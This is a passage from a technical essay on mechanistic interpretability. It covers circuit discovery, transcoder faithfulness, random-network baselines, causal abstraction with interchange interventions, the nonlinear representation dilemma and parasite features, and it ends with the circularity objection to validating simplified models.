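Two circuits with different edges may also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models in the Pythia family of open language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different edges, but the differences did not seem to reflect a special mechanism for copying rare words. Edges that appeared only with one group of words also helped with the other groups. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits'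 performance.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different parts. The method correctly found that the circuits for the two rules behaved differently.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 fall into two groups, depending on how the prompt is worded, and that the two groups share almost no edges. It infers that GPT-2 uses different circuits for different wordings. That may be true, but the low overlap is not enough to show it. Running each group's circuits on the other group's prompts would be a better test.

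### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

The units in an MLP layer are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder reads the same input x as the layer and tries to reproduce its output using a large set of units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ × (penalty for active features).

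T(x) is the transcoder's output, and λ controls how much accuracy is sacrificed in training to keep the number of active features low. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders to circuit research, using language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces a language model's MLPs with a type of transcoder and traces how the features affect one another in the resulting "replacement model".

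Here the remainder is the part of the layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Small errors can add up when many transcoders run together, because each one receives inputs that the earlier ones have altered. *DifFRACT* (2026) therefore scores its 32 transcoders for an image generator both layer by layer and by the images that result when all 32 replace their layers at once. The normalized squared error is at most 0.011 in the layers that handle the prompt text but between 0.04 and 0.30 in those that handle the image, a difference that a single average would hide.

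A transcoder can have almost no error and still compute the output differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a network that takes a list of numbers and gives the absolute value of each. It uses two units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these units. He then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single input, which had 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature that responded to this input and produced the whole output. Using one feature instead of three reduced the penalty, but the original network has no special response to that input.

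The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the new feature's activity is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2, and this feature alone sets the first three outputs. On the repeated input, the transcoder correctly outputs 1, 1 and 1. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder outputs 0.9 for all three.

Olah addresses this by training the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in its input. In the toy model, this removed the memorizing feature. He calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where one unit may help represent many features.

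### A copy that skips a step

*Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write directly to every later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this lets the copy leave out intermediate steps. A longer account of the same work describes a two-layer network that the researchers built by hand, with four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second computes whether both are true.

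They trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. When the researchers gave each layer its own transcoder, the second step remained. The penalty helps explain the difference, because it is much smaller for letting an active feature write to another layer than for activating a new feature.

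The same thing may happen in real models. Gemma-2-2B has memorized a common software license in which the word "sell" follows a list of verbs. Separate transcoders for each layer suggest that the model predicts "sell" partly with features that respond to any list of present-tense verbs. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead, and they saw a similar change with a license they had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its circuit suggested pure memorization.

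This is good evidence that the verb features affect the model's output, but it does not show which account of the memorized text is right. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be correct in this case. They also note that a lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs but may not be feasible for a language model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar brackets

The flaw in Olah's transcoder could be detected near a familiar input. Other simplified copies match the original on familiar data but fail when the data differ in a systematic way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. The networks had to choose the right closing bracket for one that had opened at least 10 positions earlier. They were almost always right,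 even on arrangements not seen in training, but on strings with deeper nesting they were right about 75% of the time.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention by compressing the numbers that determine which positions it attends to, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the copy matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the copy often disagreed with the original, even though the original still performed almost perfectly. The strongest dimensions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, which may be enough for the familiar arrangements.

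Another simplification restricted the network's attention to the highest-scoring position. This copy handled new arrangements well, but with deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original. A simplified copy can therefore make a network appear worse or better at handling new data than it is.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer networks that had learned to predict Java code one character at a time. Simplifying one attention head changed more predictions in other programming languages than in Java. The head with the largest effect helps to repeat names from earlier in the code. When it was simplified, the copy's predictions matched the original's on 75% of repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. They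 simplified only one part at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger errors.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Their standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the number of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need a similar check. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method finds an equally good explanation for it, the method's success on a trained network is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

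The paper tests this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The words themselves carry much of this information, and it can survive a pass through random layers. A probe's success on the other layers is therefore no sign that BERT learned to compute the information, though those layers may still contain it.

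The formal test compares the method's score on the trained network with its scores on B random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + B).

With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 are enough to get below 0.05. A researcher could test a circuit in the same way, by running the search that found it on random networks and measuring how well the resulting circuits reproduce those networks' outputs. This would show whether the search finds good circuits even in random networks, but it would not help the researcher choose among several good circuits in a trained network.

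For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. The explanation e has to answer questions q about the network, such as what it would output if one part had a certain value. Its error is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer, e's answer),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers must state which questions they are asking, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. If the best explanation still has a large error, they are considering the wrong kind. If several tie for the lowest error, they should report all of them.

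The paper's example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit that omits a part sets it to 0. Three circuits match the network's ordinary outputs perfectly, but they give different answers when an experimenter sets A or B to 1:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
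| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who prefers the smallest circuit will omit either A or B, and has no reason to choose one over the other. Only the larger circuit gives the correct answer to all the questions. In a network this small, it is obvious which interventions to try, but in a language model, much of the difficulty is finding them.

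### Testing an explanation on the original network

Intervening on the original network can reveal errors that do not show up in a circuit's own outputs. When Chen and colleagues deleted their 1,158-edge circuit from GPT-2 and left the rest of the network in place, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. Yet 93% of the 1,289-edge circuit remained, and that circuit had worked perfectly by itself. So a circuit's ability to do a task by itself does not show that it could do the task inside the network without the other circuit.

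Removing parts one at a time can also make it look as if none of them matters. Deleting any one of the three edges in the smallest circuit left GPT-2's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models distinguish living from nonliving things. Removing a circuit's 20 top-ranked parts from GPT-2 reduced the faithfulness score to 0.014, while removing control sets left it above 0.7. Results were similar for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The damage therefore came from losing those particular parts, although this does not show what they compute.

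The equivalent test for a transcoder is to interrupt the original network where the copy shows nothing happening. When the link between the two layers of the hand-built four-input network is cut, the network no longer gives the right answer. The second layer is therefore not redundant, although it looks redundant in the cross-layer transcoder. The size of a connection between features is a poor substitute for this test. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual connections affected a model's training loss and found both helpful and harmful ones among the largest and among the smallest.

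Formal tests of whole circuits remain uncommon. *CircuitKIT* compares each of its twelve circuits with a random one of the same size, and all twelve do better. But in the five cases where it could calculate a ratio, the advantage ranged from as little as 1.2 times to 7.2 times. Beating a random circuit is also a low standard, which all 85 of the perfect XOR circuits would probably meet. In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed stricter hypothesis tests for circuits. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary for the behavior.

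## Causal abstraction: testing a high-level account by swapping internal states

A circuit shows which parts of a network are enough for a task, but not the steps they carry out. An algorithm describes those steps and need not mention units or layers. Someone might propose, for example, that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. To test this, a researcher can change the intermediate sum in both the algorithm and the network and see whether their outputs change in the same way. Causal abstraction is the theory behind such tests. It offers a way to distinguish systems like the adding machine and the stored list, which give the same outputs and differ only inside.

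### Two models and a map between them

The network and the algorithm are both causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The network is the low-level model, L, with a variable for every unit, and the algorithm is the high-level model, H, with only a few variables. An alignment map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm.

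*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a compact definition of the simplest kind of alignment. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and a function converts the group's state into a value of the variable. Units that correspond to no variable form a leftover group. The algorithm therefore omits the leftover units and any differences between states of a group that the function converts to the same value.

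Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the central condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and Run gives the values of all the variables after a model runs. To compute the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two sides are equal for every intervention in a stated set.

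Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that simplifying a model in this way consists of three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They also treat ordinary output tests as a special case, in which the high-level model has only an input and an output. Such a model can match the network perfectly even though it doesn't describe the network's internal steps.

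An account can meet the condition without being useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an abstraction of itself under a map that changes nothing.

### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first computes S = a + b and that a particular group of units holds S. In the base run, the input is (1, 2, 3), so S is 3 and the output is 6. In the source run, the input is (4, 5, 6), so S is 9 and the output is 15.

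In an interchange intervention, the researcher records the group's state in the source run, then reruns the network on the base input with the group's state replaced by the recorded one. In the algorithm, the same swap changes S from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network outputs 12, the group does affect the answer. A probe cannot show this, because units can contain information that the network never uses. But this particular swap cannot show that the group holds a + b. Each number in the source is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so swapping the sum of any two of them gives 12. A source of (3, 6, 8) separates the possibilities:

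| What the swapped units hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (3, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses about how a small GPT-2 model, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10, computes the sum. At each layer, the network may have added none of the numbers yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three. Each possibility predicts different results from swapping internal states.

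Researchers summarize many swaps by the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps).

Some swaps succeed by coincidence. If each number is drawn at random from 1 to 10, a + b is the same in the source and the base 6.7% of the time, so a group of units that has no effect on the output would still score 6.7%. A group that holds the full sum would score 10%, because c is the same in both 10% of the time. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score 50%, so a score of 80% would be much weaker evidence there than in the addition task.

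### Different states with the same value

Swaps can also test conditional irrelevance directly, by changing the details of a group's state while keeping the algorithm's variable the same. The inputs (4, 5, 6), (2, 7, 1) and (8, 1, 10) all have S = 9, but they may leave the group in three different states. If S is the only thing about the group that matters, all three states must produce 12 in the base run. Let h and h′ be two states of the group, r the state of everything else that the swap leaves alone, and π the function that converts the group's state to a value of S. The requirement is

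if π(h) = π(h′), then output(h, r) = output(h′, r).

Suppose instead that the three states produce 12, 12 and 14. Then something about the group other than S affects the output. If all three produce 13, these swaps provide no evidence that the omitted details matter, but either the algorithm's rule or the value that π assigns is wrong. A researcher can find out whether an omitted detail is responsible by comparing swaps that share the same value of S, but not from the overall accuracy, which counts both results as failures.

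Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which it is clear why the details are irrelevant. A small network takes two pairs of objects, with each object coded as 0 or 1, and outputs whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, one unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are 0 if the objects match. If the objects differ, one unit is 1 and the other is 0.

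The alignment map counts the pair as "same" if the two units are equal and as "different" otherwise, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "different". Later units use only the sum of the two, so once the network has computed whether the objects match, it doesn't matter which unit is 1.

### Learning the map

In trained networks, variables seldom have units to themselves. Suppose two units in an adding network have the activities

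u = S + 2c and v = 2S − c,

and the network's output is (3u + v)/5, which equals S + c. For the input (1, 2, 3), u is 9 and v is 3. For (4, 5, 6), u is 21 and v is 12. Swapping u alone gives an output of 13.2, and swapping v alone gives 7.8, so neither unit holds S. But S equals (u + 2v)/5. If we swap this combination and keep c at 3, both units become 15, and the output is 12.

Searching for such combinations by hand is impractical, and Méloux and colleagues note that testing many possible mappings can be computationally expensive. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to learn them, called distributed alignment search. It rotates the space of a layer's activity so that a few of the new coordinates hold the variable, swaps those coordinates and rotates back. In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025),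 in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, slightly adapted, the new state is

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D) W h_base + D W h_source].

W is the rotation, or sometimes a more general linear map. D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I is the matrix that changes nothing. The network's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts W to minimize

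−(1/N) Σ log p(y | base input, ĥ),

where y is the algorithm's output after the same swap and N is the number of swaps. Training thus looks for the rotation that makes the network behave as much like the algorithm as possible. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

At first, researchers had to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this choice with a learned mask and applied the method to Alpaca, a language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used distributed alignment search to study addition in Llama.

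Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier researchers studied a network trained to compare pairs of objects and could not find a separate group of units for each pair's relation. But the network matched the two-step algorithm after the activity of a hidden layer was rotated.

### States that swaps never reach

A swap can only insert a state that some input produced. If a and b range from 1 to 10, then S ranges from 2 to 20, and no swap can test what would happen if S were 25 or 4.5. Even within this range, a sample may miss rare failures, because the 1,000 possible inputs make a million combinations of base and source. Similarly, the definition in *Arithmetic in the Wild* requires the match only for the pairs of inputs in a given dataset.

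The network that compares pairs shows how a claim can hold for every possible swap and still fail in states that no swap produces. Its units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) cannot both be 1, so no swap sets both to 1. If an experimenter did so directly, the map would classify the pair as "same" because the units are equal, but the network would treat the objects as different because the units' sum is not 0.

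Swaps also never set the leftover units directly. In the same network, the second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. Its units change only when their inputs do, and altering them directly could change the answer without any corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Even a perfect score therefore does not show how the network would respond to damage or to having its activity forced to unusual values.

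Swaps can also produce states that no input produces. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top gives a point about 1.41r from the center, outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps will produce such states unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found unnatural states in practice with several methods, including the one used on Alpaca.

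These states are sometimes harmless, for example when later layers ignore what makes them unusual. But they may also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and that happens to give the predicted output. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps swapped states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty made the swapped states more natural without reducing the accuracy. This is reassuring, although they present the method as only a first step.

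### A map that supplies the missing computation

A rotation is one kind of map, but the general definition allows any reversible map, and this creates a serious difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit that shows it. The circuit does the same task of comparing two pairs, using two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer in one step from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

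This does not look like an algorithm that judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgments. But suppose we define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ are equal". Then, for every input, B₂ correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. The map is also reversible, since we can work out D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂.

In a base run where both pairs match, B₁, B₂, D₁ and D₂ are all 1. We swap in B₁ = 0 from a run in which the first pair differs. The two-step algorithm predicts that the answer will change to 0. To make B₁ equal to 0 while B₂ stays at 1, we have to set both D₁ and D₂ to 0, and the output copies D₂. The prediction is correct, but only because applying the map computes the new answer and stores it in D₂.

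Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps exist very generally. Their theorem covers any algorithm that solves the task on ordinary inputs, and any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
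3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

Large networks plausibly meet most of these assumptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a newly initialized transformer almost surely keeps different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that some language models may be unable to produce every possible word, but cite evidence that in practice models usually can.

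The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In each layer, the map assigns every natural state its own code and writes that code, in some form, into every coordinate. The coordinate for S therefore identifies the entire input, which determines the value of S. A swap puts the source's code in this coordinate and leaves the base's codes in the others, creating a mixture that no ordinary run contains.

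We can therefore choose which network state the map assigns to the mixture. The mixture identifies both inputs, so it determines the output that the algorithm would give after the swap, and we choose an unused network state that produces this output. There are always enough such states. Slightly changing a state that clearly favors one output does not change the output, so uncountably many states produce each output, and the map needs only countably many.

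In the earlier swap of (3, 6, 8) into (1, 2, 3), a map that supports the hypothesis that the network computes a + b first sends the mixture to a state that outputs 12. A map that supports computing b + c first sends it to a state that outputs 15. Another algorithm computes a − b and then adds 2b + c, which also gives the right sum for ordinary inputs. A map that supports this algorithm sends the mixture to a state that outputs 4. All three accounts get a perfect score on the same network.

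Conditional irrelevance holds in each case because the map assigns states in whatever way makes it hold. The digital sphinx had a similar problem because its trained decoder, which connected a network to a body, could turn almost any activity into a realistic walk. Here the flexible component is the map, which connects the network to the explanation.

### Random networks with high scores

A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They used small three-layer networks that compared pairs of objects, and replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with these nonlinear maps. With rotations, it fell considerably in the third layer, which on its own might suggest that the network had stopped representing the relations separately.

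They then tried networks with random weights, which had not learned any algorithm. The most flexible map still reached an accuracy of over 80%, though guessing would be right about half the time if the answers were balanced.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on a task that requires working out, for example, that John gave the flowers to Mary. The algorithm they proposed for the task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of every size tested. They also worked, though less well, for fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

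The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not apply to the models that fail at it. A high score here is not evidence that a network can do the task, let alone that it uses a particular algorithm.

One hypothesis, an algorithm that begins by copying the first object in the comparison task, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the nonlinear map was too small. Practical limits therefore still offer some protection, but that protection depends on the power of the map, not on how the network works.

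Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the nonlinear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, they can find any algorithm in any network.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem since at least the 1980s. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if performing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational states, almost any physical system performs almost any computation. A common reply was to require that the system's parts also have the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the argument, because its maps respect those relations.

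### Allowing only linear maps

Linear maps are a good place to start because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can easily use a variable that lies along a straight direction. Linear maps also did better at distinguishing trained from untrained networks. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, even before that point, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

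Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear maps but admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so it too may have been performing part of the task itself.

Networks can also encode information nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a signal and its position in the signal's size, so no fixed set of directions separates the positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear encoding in a pretrained large language model. The lack of examples gives some support to linear maps, but most searches had assumed linearity and so were very unlikely to find a nonlinear encoding.

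Linear maps can also connect things that are unrelated in the network, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine giving a language model an extra unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot change the model's behavior. Yet a rotation can make it appear that gender controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

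Suppose the new unit, g, is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman. Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n is −1 in each of them. Apart from a change of scale, g + n and g − n are a rotated pair of coordinates:

| | g + n | g − n | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a man | −4 | −2 | −3 | −1 | singular |
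| Sentence about a woman | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | singular |
| Man's sentence with the woman's g + n | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | plural |

The swap makes the verb plural because n also contains the difference in gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, which combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with a causally unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that a linear map can always combine directions in this way if the inputs are far enough apart in one direction relative to their spread, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

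They found a real example of this kind in Pythia-1B, without adding any units. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. It made the subject's gender strongly affect the number of the verb, though no competent English speaker would follow such a rule. Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

### A carry that the model does not need

Nobody would propose that gender determines verb number, so that parasite is unlikely to mislead anyone, but a second example is more worrying. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens, and a published benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might do the same. If they do, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

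Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but searches using rotations had not found a carry variable in it. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found coordinates that controlled the tens digit as the algorithm predicts. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model has a carry variable that rotations were too simple to reveal.

They then moved the model's internal state to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how its answers changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed along the other. In ordinary use, both kinds of sum lay in a region where the answer did not change. They did the same for the real rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, and found that sentences with plural subjects already lay in the part of the plane that produces plural verbs.

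Removing the plane from the model lowered its arithmetic accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Intervening on the same carry direction could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do. These results are good evidence that the coordinates can control the answer but that the model does not normally use them to carry.

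### New inputs, simpler maps and untrained copies

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because someone with the map could use it to control the network. They deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested situations.

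If a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, for example, we might suppose that the child judges each pair and then compares the judgments. We would then predict that the child could also handle a pair of arrows, once they can tell up from down. We can't make this prediction from an algorithm that exists only through a complicated map, because nothing determines how the map should apply to arrows.

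In a similar test, Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear map had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names absent from training. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists for a given set of inputs, not that anyone could learn it from some of those inputs and apply it to the rest.

This check is useful, but how useful depends on how the new inputs differ from the training examples. The high scores on random networks also came from held-out examples, though those resembled the training examples more closely. The map for the carry also worked on held-out sums. A map that depends on memorizing particular inputs will usually fail on unfamiliar ones, but one that connects two unrelated directions may keep working wherever both directions exist.

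Penalizing complicated maps has a similar weakness. A penalty would count against an eight-layer map, and there is evidence that complexity is informative, since maps with only one or two layers eventually aligned the Pythia model perfectly as its training progressed. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who used probes argued about this for years and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never resolved it. The map that found the carry was also barely more complex than a rotation, so a reasonable penalty would probably have allowed it.

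A researcher can also learn maps of the same kind for untrained copies of the network, much as others have proposed for circuits. If a linear map does well only on the trained network, training must have made some difference. The eight-layer map for Pythia fails this check because it did almost perfectly on both the trained and untrained networks.

But that difference need not be the proposed algorithm. The parasite in Pythia-1B depends on a direction that controls whether verbs are singular or plural, and a network has to learn English to have one. An untrained copy would probably fail the test, so the parasite would look like a genuine feature.

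### Checking what later layers use

The carry failed because of evidence about how the model ordinarily operates, which none of these other checks requires. Similar evidence would show that the circuit whose output copies D₂ does not run the two-step algorithm. The map for that circuit requires D₁ to represent the first pair's relation. A two-step algorithm would give wrong answers if the value it computes for the first pair were fixed, but holding D₁ at any value during an ordinary run of the circuit leaves the output unchanged.

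For the adding network, a researcher could remove the direction that supposedly holds a + b and see whether the sums become wrong. They could also check whether the direction's value determines how a and b affect the output in ordinary runs. If the direction passes only the swapping test, that success may come more from the map than from the network's own computation.

It is harder to say exactly what counts as use. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can succeed by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an account can be true even if the swap involves an ignored direction, because a real variable may lie partly along it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore base their definition on whether the two directions are causally unrelated. They concede that this is difficult to define for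 a deep network, and offer only conditions they think are generally sufficient.

Keeping swapped states close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues propose, will catch some false maps but not all. A parasite can move the network into a state that is common, but not for that input. For example, the network could process a sentence about one woman and end up in a state typical of sentences about several people. The state itself would not look unusual.

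The small drop in Llama's accuracy is strong evidence against the proposed carry, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama could still have a carry that it encodes nonlinearly, which neither a rotation nor the slightly more flexible map would find. A map flexible enough to find it might also find carries that the model does not use.

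## The circularity objection

One objection to treating a model's success as evidence that its omissions are harmless is that the reasoning is circular. To know which tests are enough, a modeler has to know which mechanisms matter, but the tests were supposed to reveal that. Sutter, Yao and colleagues exposed the false carry in Llama because they already knew one way a map can mislead. Alonso and Marder could delete the H current from their simulated circuits because their equations had a term for it. Both tests depended on having some idea of what might matter.

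In the kettle example, someone who suspects that air pressure affects boiling will test the kettle on a mountain, while someone who doesn't will keep testing it at sea level. Each considers their own tests sufficient based on an opinion about air pressure that they held before testing anything. They can't avoid relying on such opinions by running every possible test, because the list is endless. If the objection is right, a good match never supports the claim that an omitted detail is irrelevant, since anyone who accepts the tests as sufficient has already assumed that it is.

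The objection combines three complaints, which need different answers:

- Modelers choose which behaviors count, so they can make an omission irrelevant by choosing behaviors that it doesn't affect.
- Modelers adjust a model to fit some data, then cite its agreement with the same data as evidence for it.
- Researchers trust a test because the models they favor pass it, and favor those models because they pass the test.

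### Choosing the behaviors first

Whether an omission matters depends on which behavior the model is meant to match, but this does not make the claim circular. Someone who asks only whether a rock will break a window, and ignores the pattern of the cracks, has narrowed the question but has not decided the answer. For exact matches, the theory of finite-state machines guarantees that only one smallest machine fits the chosen behaviors, regardless of what the modeler hoped to find.

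Weisberg, in *Validating Idealized Models*, builds this dependence on purpose into an account of what it means to validate a model. An idealized model is false in many respects, so there is little point in testing whether it is true. Researchers can instead test the claim that it is similar to its target, to some degree, for a stated purpose. That claim is either true or false. In simplified form, Weisberg's measure of similarity is

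S = (shared features) / (shared features + features that only one of the two has),

where each feature counts in proportion to its importance for the purpose.

One of his examples is the ecologist Wissel's 1992 model of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. These forests were patchy, with trees of various species and ages growing where the beeches were thin. The model divides the land into squares, and each square passes from open ground to birch, then mixed woodland, then mature beech, and back to open ground. When an old beech falls, sunlight reaches the trunk of its neighbor to the north and may kill it. With this rule, a random arrangement of squares soon becomes patchy.

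The model leaves out tree heights. Suppose patchiness has a weight of 3, the order of the stages a weight of 1, and the layers of foliage at different heights a weight of 0. The model scores 4/4, or 1. A researcher who wants to study how much light reaches the ground might give the layers a weight of 4, and the same model would score 4/8, or 0.5. The researcher's purpose changes the score, but no choice of weights can make the squares form patches if the model's rules don't produce them.

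Modelers can also choose a behavior without knowing what causes it. A later model of the same forests, called BEFORE, includes heights and storms. According to Weisberg, its makers did not know in advance which mechanisms were important. They chose a structure in which patches could arise but wrote no rule requiring them, and the patches appeared. Wissel's model produces patches without storms, so this result does not show that storms matter to patchiness. But storms in BEFORE also keep neighboring squares at similar stages of growth, a more specific pattern that researchers can look for in real forests.

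A modeler might still pick the behaviors after seeing which ones the model gets right. Fixing the list beforehand can prevent this. Weisberg describes a procedure by Volker Grimm and colleagues in which researchers first state the patterns they have observed, then compare models with them. In one case, two models described how herders in northern Cameroon negotiate with farmers for pasture. Herders in the first model considered only the cost, while those in the second remembered who had agreed or refused before. Real herders maintain ties across many villages, and only the model with memory reproduced this.

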